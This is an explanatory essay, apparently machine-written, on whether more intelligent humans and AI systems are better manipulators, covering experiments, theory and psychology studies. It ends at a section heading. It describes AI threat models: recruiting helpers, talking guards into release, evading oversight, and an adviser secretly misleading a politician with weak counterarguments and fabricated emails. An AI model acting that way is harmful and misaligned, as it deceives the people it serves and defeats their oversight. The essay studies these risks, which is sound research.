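# Does greater intelligence bring greater ability to manipulate people, and does the relationship scale?

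## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Many accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) include the assumption that a system much more intelligent than people would also be much better at manipulating them. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how advanced systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, use this assumption to explain how a computer program could come to control things outside the computer. Evidence on this assumption is scattered across philosophy, psychology, the study of animal behaviour and a growing set of experiments in which language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text) talk with volunteers.

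An AI system on a server cannot lift, build or guard anything by itself. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that it could get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them. They compare such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a narrower use of manipulation, to help a system evade human oversight.

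Only one of the four routes that Yudkowsky and Soares list, trickery, is plainly manipulation. Payment and polite requests require little skill at manipulation, and blackmail is closer to coercion. Some form of the threat model could therefore hold even if greater intelligence brought no greater ability to manipulate. The assumption that intelligence brings this ability matters most when people would refuse to help if they understood what they were doing, such as a laboratory assistant who does not know what the samples are for.

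### Three separate claims

The assumption combines three separate claims. The first is that more intelligent people are better at manipulating others than less intelligent people. The second is that, among existing AI models, the more capable ones are better at manipulation. The third is an extrapolation that the improvement continues beyond the human range, so that a system far more intelligent than the smartest humans would also be far better at manipulation than the best human manipulators.

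Even if psychologists proved that more intelligent people are better at manipulation, it would not follow that the same is true of models. People who do well on reasoning tests also tend to have larger vocabularies and more schooling, and either of these might explain their skill at manipulation. They have also all grown up among other people, which no model has. A developer can raise a model's test scores by training it on programming and mathematics, which has no obvious bearing on how to persuade a suspicious stranger. It is also possible that the relationship holds for models but not for people. IQ may hardly matter among adults, because nearly all of them understand other people well enough, while early language models may become much more persuasive simply by learning to hold a coherent conversation.

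Even if persuasiveness rises from model to model, we can't tell from that alone whether it will keep rising past the human range. For example, four hypothetical models, each more capable than the last, might shift opinion by 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points. Each gain is half the one before, and if that pattern continues, the shift will never exceed 8 points. The limit might lie in the audience, since some people have settled views, some stop listening and some call a friend before they act. Headroom is the gap between the best persuasion that people achieve and the most that any persuader could achieve. If it is small, a model could beat every human persuader and still not be much more dangerous than the best of them.

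Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sorts persuaders into four tiers: the median person, the median professional at the relevant job, the human peak (such as Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy), and the superhuman, which is meaningfully better than the peak in several important dimensions. Superhuman persuasion is easier to test if we define it separately for each task, as persuading better than the best human specialists do. A model might then be superhuman at collecting small donations but mediocre at negotiating ceasefires.

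### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, and it includes honest argument. For example, a doctor can persuade a patient to take a drug by showing her the trial results and answering her questions.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, instead of giving them reasons they can assess. It does not require false statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a physician makes clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug, and the intimidated patient gives in.

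Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. If the physician tells the patient that the drug has no side effects, knowing that it has several, he has lied, but he has deceived her only if she believes him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls "deceive" a success verb for this reason.

Research on AI often nests the terms this way. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation and place deception inside manipulation; Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, do the same. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation does not have to leave anyone with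 a false belief. But usage varies, so two writers who both call AI "persuasive" may well be making different claims. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch uses it for a family of abilities that includes deceiving people, hijacking their attention and discovering new religions.

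Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the proposed definitions by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each group has difficulty accounting for ordinary examples. Most people would call it manipulative when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, even though the teenager hides nothing and tricks nobody. Many authors still make hiddenness central, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert. A definition with an "or" in it, like the one above, covers all these cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. That seems acceptable for measurement, since a definition limited to hidden influence would leave out guilt trips and peer pressure, which may be among the more effective tactics.

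Selective use of facts is harder to classify. Suppose a salesman tells a customer about the four trials in which a supplement worked and leaves out the nine in which it did not. Everything he says is true and she can check it, but she cannot check how he chose which trials to mention. Jones and Bergen cite this kind of selection as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice because one speaker often does both. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

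Whether the salesman is manipulating the customer depends on the impression he means to leave. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made in order to mislead. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. The salesman does the same if he is counting on the customer to think the four trials are the whole record. A barrister may leave out just as much, but the jury knows that she speaks for one side and that it will hear from the other. Experiments on AI persuasion often fall between these two cases, because researchers instruct a model to argue for one side and do not always tell the listener that they have done so.

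It is awkward to say that a language model "means" or "intends" something, so Jones and Bergen look at behaviour and its causes. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained such text, developers rewarded it for persuading, or a user's instructions call for it. They call deception strategic when a system can give true answers but selectively gives deceptive ones where rewards or instructions favour them. An experimenter can check for that pattern without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

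### Disposition, skill and volume

Psychologists measure manipulative disposition, or how willing someone is to manipulate others, with Machiavellianism scales. These are questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with cynical and calculating statements. A high score is evidence of that willingness, but the person may still be bad at manipulating others.

The same gap appears in language models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants and Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a version with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use these cues, and that the researchers had told not to deceive or invent misinformation.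 The researchers counted cues only in conversations about public policy, where 30.3% of the first version's responses contained at least one, against 8.8% of the second's. Participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two versions.

In finance and health, the manipulative instructions brought an advantage on some outcomes, so the results don't show that the cues are useless. The 30.3% figure also reflects compliance with a prompt. The 8.8% figure is closer to measuring a disposition, although the researchers supplied the goal in that case too.

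Counting manipulative acts can overstate or understate how much the ability to manipulate rises with intelligence. Developers might train their most capable models to refuse manipulative requests, and the count would fall even as the models' skill at manipulation rose. A clever person might rarely manipulate people because honest argument usually gets her what she wants.

Throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time, is another separate advantage. Jones and Bergen treat the speed and low cost of AI writing as a source of influence independent of how persuasive any single text is. A model of ordinary skill could reach a million people while a gifted canvasser reached forty, without being any more intelligent than the canvasser. Throughput also matters within a single conversation. If a model writes three paragraphs in the time a person needs for two sentences, it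 may win because it writes faster.

### Three meanings of intelligence

General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind a person's scores on varied mental tests. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on number series and shape puzzles, and psychologists usually report that shared tendency as IQ.

General capability is an AI model's overall performance across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems in subjects such as programming and science. It is the closest counterpart to g for machines, but the two are different quantities. Researchers derive g from how test scores vary among people, who are fairly similar to one another, whereas a model's abilities depend on what its developers trained it for and can be very uneven across subjects.

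The broadest definition of intelligence is an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", from Legg and Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). It is not based on tests. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) explains that they reached a definition of this kind by collecting experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and extracting the essential features. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word similarly in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of their supplement. They think of an intelligent character as one who does powerful cognitive work and tends to succeed at its objectives, and they complain that Hollywood instead portrays someone who has memorised science facts and is bad at romance.

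With intelligence in this sense, the claim is true by definition, because getting people to do things is one of the most common goals. No experiment on persuasion could count against it, because if a supposedly superintelligent system were hopeless at persuasion, a defender of the definition would conclude that the system was not so intelligent. The claim can fail for modest differences in intelligence if "general ability" is a kind of average, since a system could then get better at engineering, get worse at persuasion and still be more intelligent overall. This exception does not apply to the system in the threat model, which is assumed to be better than people at practically everything, including persuasion.

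The broad definition reasonably describes what people fear, even if it amounts to defining intelligence as power, as Dwarkesh Patel concedes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *the mistake of conflating intelligence*. But it can't be used to determine whether the systems companies are building will become what it describes. Researchers can measure g and general capability without measuring persuasion, provided that none of the benchmarks they use tests it. Whether greater intelligence brings greater ability to manipulate people is therefore an empirical question only if intelligence means g or general capability.

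### How to compute a persuasive effect

Most experiments report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people exposed to a persuader and a control group. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people how strongly they support a new tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign half to a conversation with an AI model that argues for the tax, and the rest to a conversation about something else. Then everyone answers the question again.

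| Group (invented figures) | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Control | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is (50 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 8 points. The control group's 2-point change comes from influences other than the persuader, such as the morning's news or answering the same question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these influences should affect both equally, and the subtraction removes them. Simon reports that in a real British experiment with more than 42,000 participants and 19 language models, attitudes moved by around 10 points compared with a control group.

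An effect is hard to interpret without knowing what the control group did. In the Google DeepMind studies, the control group read static cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. On one health measure, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards, but it may still have persuaded quite a few people. Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. If 30 of 100 people who talk to a model change sides, and 20 of 100 card readers do, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80. The odds ratio is then about 1.7, and the difference is 10 percentage points.

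A single effect also can't show whether persuasion increases with intelligence. To test that, researchers need to compare several persuaders who differ in g or in general capability, give them the same topics, similar audiences and equal time, and check whether the effect rises with the score. If a model that scores 60 on a set of benchmarks moves people's attitudes by 6 points, and one that scores 80 moves them by 8, the slope is one point of attitude for every ten points of benchmark score. But the second model may also have had different post-training, the further training that developers apply after a model's initial training on text. If that training rewarded persuasion, the slope combines its effect with that of general capability.

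The result also doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. The model could have produced the same 8 points by citing sound evidence about the tax or by inventing a scandal about the tax's opponents. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy because honest and manipulative cues may both change a person's mind. To learn about manipulation, researchers have to measure the persuader's methods as well as the outcome, for instance by checking facts or counting manipulative cues. A better approach is to compare a persuader that can use any tactic with an otherwise identical one limited to honest argument. The difference between their effects is the amount that manipulation adds.

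Ethics limits how far researchers can take such a design. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in experiments on people, and they kept the stakes low. In their British study of public policy, participants could give away at most a £3 bonus.

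## Theoretical arguments for and against

An experiment with £3 at stake can't show what a system far more capable than today's models could talk people into doing. The claim that manipulation keeps improving past the human range therefore rests mostly on theory. The case for it comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower

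In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to gain power, and calls exceptional ability at any of them a "superpower". One of the six is social manipulation. An AI that had it could recruit human helpers, persuade the people guarding it to let it out, or talk a government into a policy. His reasons for expecting a superintelligent machine to have this power come down to four premises:

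1. People dominate other animals because of a fairly small mental advantage, which lets them accumulate culture and technology.
2. A machine could exceed people by far more than people differ from one another. Bostrom thinks an average human beside a beetle or a worm may be a better comparison than a genius beside an average human.
3. A machine that starts with poor social skills can acquire them, because a system that is good enough at AI research can build whatever abilities it lacks.
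4. A fully developed superintelligence would therefore excel at all six tasks, including social manipulation.

The first premise, that human success comes from general intelligence, may be wrong. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, asked why general intelligence should be the key, when people might owe their success to narrower improvements in storing and communicating information. If they do, the human example is weak evidence of what greater general intelligence would bring.

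The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Bostrom accepts that an early system might be good at programming and bad with people, but he attributes this stereotype to today's computers and the people who work with them, and sees no reason for it to apply to a mature system. However, social skill also requires practice with people, which skill at AI research doesn't supply.

Bostrom's argument is about a system that can already improve itself in any direction it needs to, so it gives little guidance on whether a model that gains ten points on a benchmark will also be more manipulative. He does not claim that a high test score implies skill at manipulation, and says that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

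*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) connects intelligence to manipulation more directly. It argues that a system that is good at explaining things will generally be good at manipulation and disinformation too, just as chemists can invert a model built to avoid toxic drugs so that it designs more toxic ones. The paper also shows mathematically that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, while accepting one that someone else has found is easy. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a persuader is deciding which of 30 true facts to mention. There are over a billion possible selections, and the listener, who could have looked up each fact, sees only the selection that worked best. A persuader with more computing power can search more selections, but each extra fact doubles their number, so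 a persuader that relied on brute search would gain less and less from each addition of computing power.

### Flaws in human minds

Yudkowsky thinks human minds are insecure, like software with undiscovered bugs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end badly, he writes that confining an AI can work only if the AI is relatively weak, because its human operators are not secure systems. The brain makes systematic errors. In one optical illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. Someone who understood the rest of the brain in enough detail might find words or images that produce false beliefs or reckless decisions just as reliably. A superintelligence would understand people better than they understand themselves, so it should find flaws that no con artist has noticed.

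It is hard to dispute that such flaws exist, but less clear that a manipulator could use them. An illusion about the length of a line doesn't make a guard open a door. A manipulator needs a flaw that leads a particular person, who may be suspicious, to take a particular action. Finding one may take many attempts, and while a hacker can restart a program after each crash, a guard remembers the last attempt and may report it. An AI might get around this by practising on a simulation of the guard, but its success would then depend on how accurately it can simulate one person from the information it has. Yudkowsky has also played a confined AI in text-only role-plays and reports that some volunteers agreed to let him out, but this is weak evidence because he never published the transcripts.

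An AI could also gain influence more slowly by earning trust, which doesn't require hidden flaws. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician with an AI adviser whose goals secretly conflict with the politician's own. The politician once dismissed the adviser's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician listens when the adviser objects. To mislead the politician later, the adviser can present the weakest available counterarguments, along with emails from angry constituents, some of which are synthetic.

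In this scenario, greater intelligence helps an adviser manipulate people by making it more useful. It is right more often, so people check its advice less. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asked what catastrophic belief an AI could instil that human advisers could not. The commenter expected developers to restrict what their systems say about the biggest questions, and worried more about a time when people can no longer follow events and have to defer to AI advisers. A politician who can still consult rival advisers, human or AI, is much harder to mislead in this way.

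### Elephants and cats

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a man facing a mouse. Davis asks whether the superintelligence might be more like an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but no great power over what mice do. He adds that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no spectacular increase in power.

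*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes. For instance, Bostrom never says that intelligence can produce omnipotence. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the question about the elephant, because Bostrom's argument still requires the extra intelligence to be of a kind that gives power over people.

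Despite his scepticism, Davis seems to accept that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn to manipulate people. His argument bears on whether it would want to. He says that a master manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral, because an AI that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage. He concludes that such an AI could be made to follow human morality without much technical difficulty. But a con artist knows very well what his victims think is honest and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

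The programmer Maciej Ceglowski makes the best-known objection in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking is vastly more intelligent than the cat and can study its behaviour for years, but Ceglowski says he can do nothing if the cat doesn't want to go in. Ceglowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server would also lack a working body. In a second version, an able-bodied Einstein tries to force the cat in. Ceglowski says that brute force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat could put up a good fight.

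One reply is that cats don't understand language, so Hawking couldn't promise the cat fish tomorrow, threaten to sell it, or tell it that the carrier led to the garden. Promises, threats and lies like these might work on a person. Hawking could also have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to get things done.

This reply doesn't fully answer Ceglowski's other point, that if the gap in intelligence is large enough, there is no guarantee the smarter mind could "think like a human", any more than we can think like a cat. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have much more information about how people think than any person has about cats. That advantage might shrink if later systems learned mainly from other sources, such as mathematics, simulations and each other. But a system doesn't have to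 think like its target to predict it, just as animal trainers do well by tracking which rewards work.

### Acting against one's own interests

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and will remain under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think that how much the target stands to lose is a neglected part of the question. In the safety tests they criticise, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Success in such tests doesn't show that a model could get someone to do something dangerous.

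They think many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world and which no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that greater intelligence will help little with these tasks because people are already close to that limit. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case of a task with little room for improvement. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence can then do no better than draw against that child. Chess had far more room for improvement, and computers are now much stronger than any human player.

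*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, claims that events are already falsifying the prediction about persuasion. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, when it could personalise its arguments, was more persuasive than human opponents in most debates. It also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Neither kind of evidence really tests the prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The deaths, if chatbots contributed to them, show that people can come to terrible harm after talking to a model, but they don't show that a model is better at causing such harm than a trained human would be.

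The reply is stronger on whether persuasion could improve far beyond the human level. Human performance at predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. People had reached the limit of their own ability and could easily have mistaken it for the limit of what was possible. The same could be true of persuasion. If the best fraudster in the world gets 2 people in 100 to hand over their savings, we can't tell from that record whether a different message would have worked on another 50.

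If persuasive skill had little room to improve, that would also provide less protection than it seems to. Suppose each attempt to recruit an accomplice has a fixed 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This advantage comes from the number of attempts, not from skill. It disappears if someone who refuses calls the police and they stop the remaining attempts.

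### Vigilance

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. If listeners had believed whatever anyone told them, speakers would have exploited them, and listeners would have evolved to stop listening. Instead, people check what they hear against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Mercier's evidence includes political campaigns and propaganda, which he says mostly fail unless they agree with what the audience already thinks.

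Mercier thinks people need careful thought to accept surprising claims, and that when they can't think carefully, they reject whatever doesn't fit what they already believe. If he is right, a manipulator who tried to overwhelm someone's judgement would make that person more stubborn. His account contradicts the common assumption that tired or distracted people will believe anything, and the broader view that the mind has flaws a clever manipulator can exploit.

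Yet people do join cults and send money to fraudsters. Mercier can answer that only a small minority of those approached do so, but that might be enough for an AI that needs only a few helpers. In his theory, people are also easier to persuade when they hear good arguments or trust the source. A very capable AI would have plenty of arguments and, like the politician's adviser, might have an excellent record.

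Some of the signs people use to judge a speaker may mislead them about a machine. A long, careful answer from a person suggests that they made an effort and probably care, but a language model can produce one in seconds for anyone. People may learn to discount such signs, as they learned to discount "Dear valued customer". Mercier's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything in a few minutes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could manipulate people after earning their trust over a year.

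### Evolution and practice

Natural selection would have favoured persuasive people, since winning allies, attracting a partner and escaping blame all affected how many children someone raised. It would have favoured skill at calculus much less. People may therefore be much closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics, and if so, AI should overtake them in mathematics long before it does in persuasion.

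But strong selection doesn't mean that human persuasion is near a physical limit. Ceglowski, setting out the case he goes on to attack, notes that someone who had seen a cheetah but no motorcycle might think nothing could go faster. Selection also favoured people who resisted persuasion. If speakers and listeners improved together, human persuaders may have only modest success because their listeners are evenly matched with them, and we can't infer from it how well a persuader that didn't evolve alongside those listeners would do. The evolutionary argument is more plausible as a prediction about the order in which AI will surpass different human abilities, but even this looks doubtful now that, as Linch reports, models out-persuade professionals in laboratory settings.

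Another argument for slow progress is that models get little practice on people. Developers can test a program written by a model within seconds, and can repeat this millions of times. Practising on a suspicious stranger requires a real person, and it may take weeks to find out whether the attempt to win them over succeeded. Reading about people teaches a model to predict what they will say, which is different from learning how to change what they do. Developers could pay thousands of people to let models try to persuade them, which is expensive, or let models practise on other models, which may not react as people do.

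A model could get around this problem in several ways. Developers already have records of a vast number of conversations with users, some of whom say the model convinced them. Many developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which reflect what people like. And a model might persuade mainly by knowing more relevant facts than its listener, which takes little social skill. But a model can learn much more from these records and ratings about winning agreement in a short conversation than about getting someone to take a serious risk next month. The argument from lack of practice is therefore most convincing for the long-term, high-stakes manipulation in the threat model. It also depends on how companies train models now, which they could change.

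In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. The evolutionary argument suggests the reverse order. Altman gave no supporting argument, and one executive's forecast is not much evidence. People sometimes quote it to support the view that intelligence brings persuasive power, but it doesn't fit that view very well. If a system can be superhuman at persuasion without being superhuman in general, the two abilities are at least partly separate, and general capability may be a poor guide to when dangerous persuasion will arrive.

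### Four possible curves

These arguments imply different relationships between persuasive effect and capability. In the formulas below, E is the persuasive effect in percentage points, C is the persuader's capability, and the other letters are constants that researchers would have to estimate from data.

| Curve | Formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | E = a + b log₂ C | Every doubling of capability adds the same number of points |
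| Saturating | E = M × C / (C + K) | Gains shrink, and the effect never exceeds M |
| Threshold | E = L if C < T; E = H if C ≥ T | Capability makes no difference until it reaches T, and then the effect jumps |
| Gap-dependent | E = b(C − R) | The effect depends on how far the persuader exceeds R, the target's ability to resist |

For the logarithmic curve, C must be a quantity that can double, such as the computing power used to train a model. If benchmark scores rise by equal steps each time computing power doubles, a graph of E against those scores will be a straight line. We would expect a logarithmic curve if persuasion were a search through a set of messages that doubles in size with every extra fact. The curve can't rise forever, because no persuader can convince more than 100% of an audience.

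The saturating curve fits Mercier's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. The effect reaches half its maximum, M, when C equals K, and 90% when C is nine times K. Headroom is M minus the best human persuader's effect. If M is 12 points and the best human achieves 9, a machine can beat that human by at most 3 points.

These two curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose four models have capabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A logarithmic curve with a = 4 and b = 2 predicts effects of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. A saturating curve with M = 12 and K = 2 predicts 4, 6, 8 and 9.6. An experiment would need very many participants to detect the 0.4-point difference for the last model. But for a model with a capability of 64, the logarithmic curve predicts 16 points and the saturating curve only 11.6.

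The threshold curve is the hardest to study using existing models. There may be a low threshold, such as the ability to hold a coherent conversation, which current models have already passed. Yudkowsky's argument suggests a second, much higher one, at which a system understands people well enough to find flaws that nobody has noticed. Between the two, better models would be no more persuasive than worse ones. Researchers could easily mistake this plateau for a ceiling, though it would be no evidence about what happens at the higher threshold.

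In the gap-dependent curve, the effect depends on the difference between the persuader's capability (C) and the target's resistance (R). The curve predicts that the same model will have a larger effect on people who are less able to resist it, and a smaller effect on people with a trustworthy AI adviser of their own. It also predicts that the effect won't change if persuaders and targets improve by the same amount. Researchers can test the first two predictions without a superintelligence by varying the targets instead of the persuader. But measuring the gap requires putting C and R on the same scale, and a person's IQ can't be compared directly with a model's benchmark score.

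Ceglowski worries that minds may be too different to understand each other, which requires a version of this curve in which the effect eventually falls. If G is the gap, C − R, one formula with this shape is E = b × G × e^(−G/h). The effect rises until the gap reaches h, then declines because the persuader understands less of how the target thinks. An experiment would show only the rise if the gap were below h for every persuader.

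## Studies of intelligence and influence among people

Psychologists have much more data on whether intelligent people are inclined to manipulate others than on whether they are good at it. They usually report their results as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. For example, if intelligence has no correlation with sales, about 50% of the more intelligent half of a company's sales staff will also be in the better-selling half. With a correlation of .2, about 56% will be, and with .4, about 63%.

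### Manipulative disposition

Personality researchers often study Machiavellianism together with narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse), and call the three the "dark triad". Two opposing hypotheses link these traits to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people exploit others more, perhaps because they are better at avoiding the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't get what they want in more respectable ways.

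O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested both hypotheses by combining earlier studies, with 48 independent samples and 10,313 participants. They excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits lay between −.05 and .03, which supports neither hypothesis. Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. For instance, more intelligent students were slightly more Machiavellian (.08), but among other adults the correlation was slightly negative (−.04). Both correlations are tiny and rest on few studies.

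A later meta-analysis by Michels (2022), *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covered 143 studies, including many of prisoners and patients.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.075 | −.100 to −.050 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | .024 | −.022 to .069 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | .025 | −.013 to .063 | 2,634 |

Only the figure for psychopathy differs reliably from zero, and it comes from Factor 2, the part of the trait that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime. The part that covers superficial charm and manipulating others had no relation to intelligence. The correlations for psychopathy varied a lot between studies, and Michels could not explain most of the variation by the participants' age or sex, the kind of sample or the tests used.

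Newer data also show almost no relationship between IQ and Machiavellianism, the trait closest to manipulative disposition. In *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) report a correlation of −.02 among 701 people. In the same sample, people with higher IQs were less narcissistic (−.20) and less sadistic (−.24). The narcissism correlation doesn't match either meta-analysis, and Erceg and colleagues say they are not sure why.

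Emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and manage one's own and other people's emotions, has a clearer, negative relationship with Machiavellianism. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, found a correlation of −.29 among 4,748 people, after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was similar whether researchers used tests with right and wrong answers (−.31) or asked people to describe themselves (−.27). Tsirimokou, Richardson and Palaskas (2021), in *Emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism*, found a similar correlation of about −.25, again with large differences between studies.

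This doesn't mean that people with high IQs are less manipulative, because emotional intelligence and g are only loosely related. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, a 2026 review of meta-analyses, cites a correlation of .25 between g and emotional intelligence as measured by a test. The negative correlation with Machiavellianism may come partly from overlap between the measures. Many psychologists regard empathy as a core part of emotional intelligence, and someone who gives cold, cynical answers on a Machiavellianism scale is unlikely to describe himself as empathetic.

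These studies use Machiavellianism scales, which measure only willingness to manipulate people, not skill at it, and a skilled liar may prefer to get a low score. Michels finds no convincing evidence that people with dark traits get ahead, although researchers in this field have often assumed that people who like to manipulate others are good at it. So it is quite possible that intelligent people are no more willing to manipulate others but succeed more often when they try. If 2% of people at every level of IQ tried to defraud someone, the correlation between IQ and willingness would be zero, even if the most intelligent of them took most of the money.

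### Sales, negotiation and leadership

Researchers have studied whether more intelligent people do better in jobs that depend on influencing others. These studies measure results instead of attitudes, but they don't separate manipulation from honest persuasion.

Selling is probably the most direct test. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (1998), Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues found that general cognitive ability correlated .40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople but only .04 with their sales. Across jobs in general, Sackett and colleagues (2023) estimate the correlation between cognitive ability and performance at .22 using data from this century, while estimates from older data average .31. More intelligent salespeople therefore impress their supervisors more than we would expect from other jobs, but they hardly sell more than their colleagues.

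According to Business Psychology, a website that summarises research, these salespeople may have helped younger colleagues sell more. A supervisor might also value accurate forecasts and clear reports, which sales figures don't capture. A third possibility is that intelligent salespeople are persuasive, but use that skill on their supervisors. That would support the claim that intelligence brings influence, but it would be odd if the skill worked on a supervisor who sees them every week and not on customers who have just met them. Some other traits predicted both outcomes. Drive to achieve, for example, correlated .25 with ratings and .41 with sales.

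Intelligence has a positive but modest correlation with leadership. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of .21, or .27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. Unlike in sales, the correlation was about as strong for objective measures of leadership as for other people's impressions. However, a leader's results depend on making good decisions as well as on getting people to follow, so part of the correlation may not reflect influence. The correlation was also stronger when observers rated how intelligent a leader seemed than when the leader took a written test, possibly because people assume that leaders are intelligent.

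Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, concluded from a meta-analysis that cognitive ability helps to predict how negotiations turn out, contrary to negotiation researchers' long-held belief that individual differences hardly mattered. The effects of individual differences were stronger in field data than in laboratory studies. But the outcomes they examined included the two sides' joint gain and the counterpart's satisfaction, as well as what each negotiator won. An intelligent negotiator may do well without manipulation, for example by noticing that the seller cares about the delivery date and the buyer about the price, and proposing a deal that leaves both better off.

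In a later experiment, *Sense and sensibility*, volunteers played an employer and a recruit who had to agree on the terms of a job. General mental ability had no relation to the outcome. People who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with a higher total value, and their counterparts gained more. The ability to read people is often supposed to be a manipulator's main asset, and negotiators who wanted to exploit their counterparts might have used it differently.

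### Lying and bluffing

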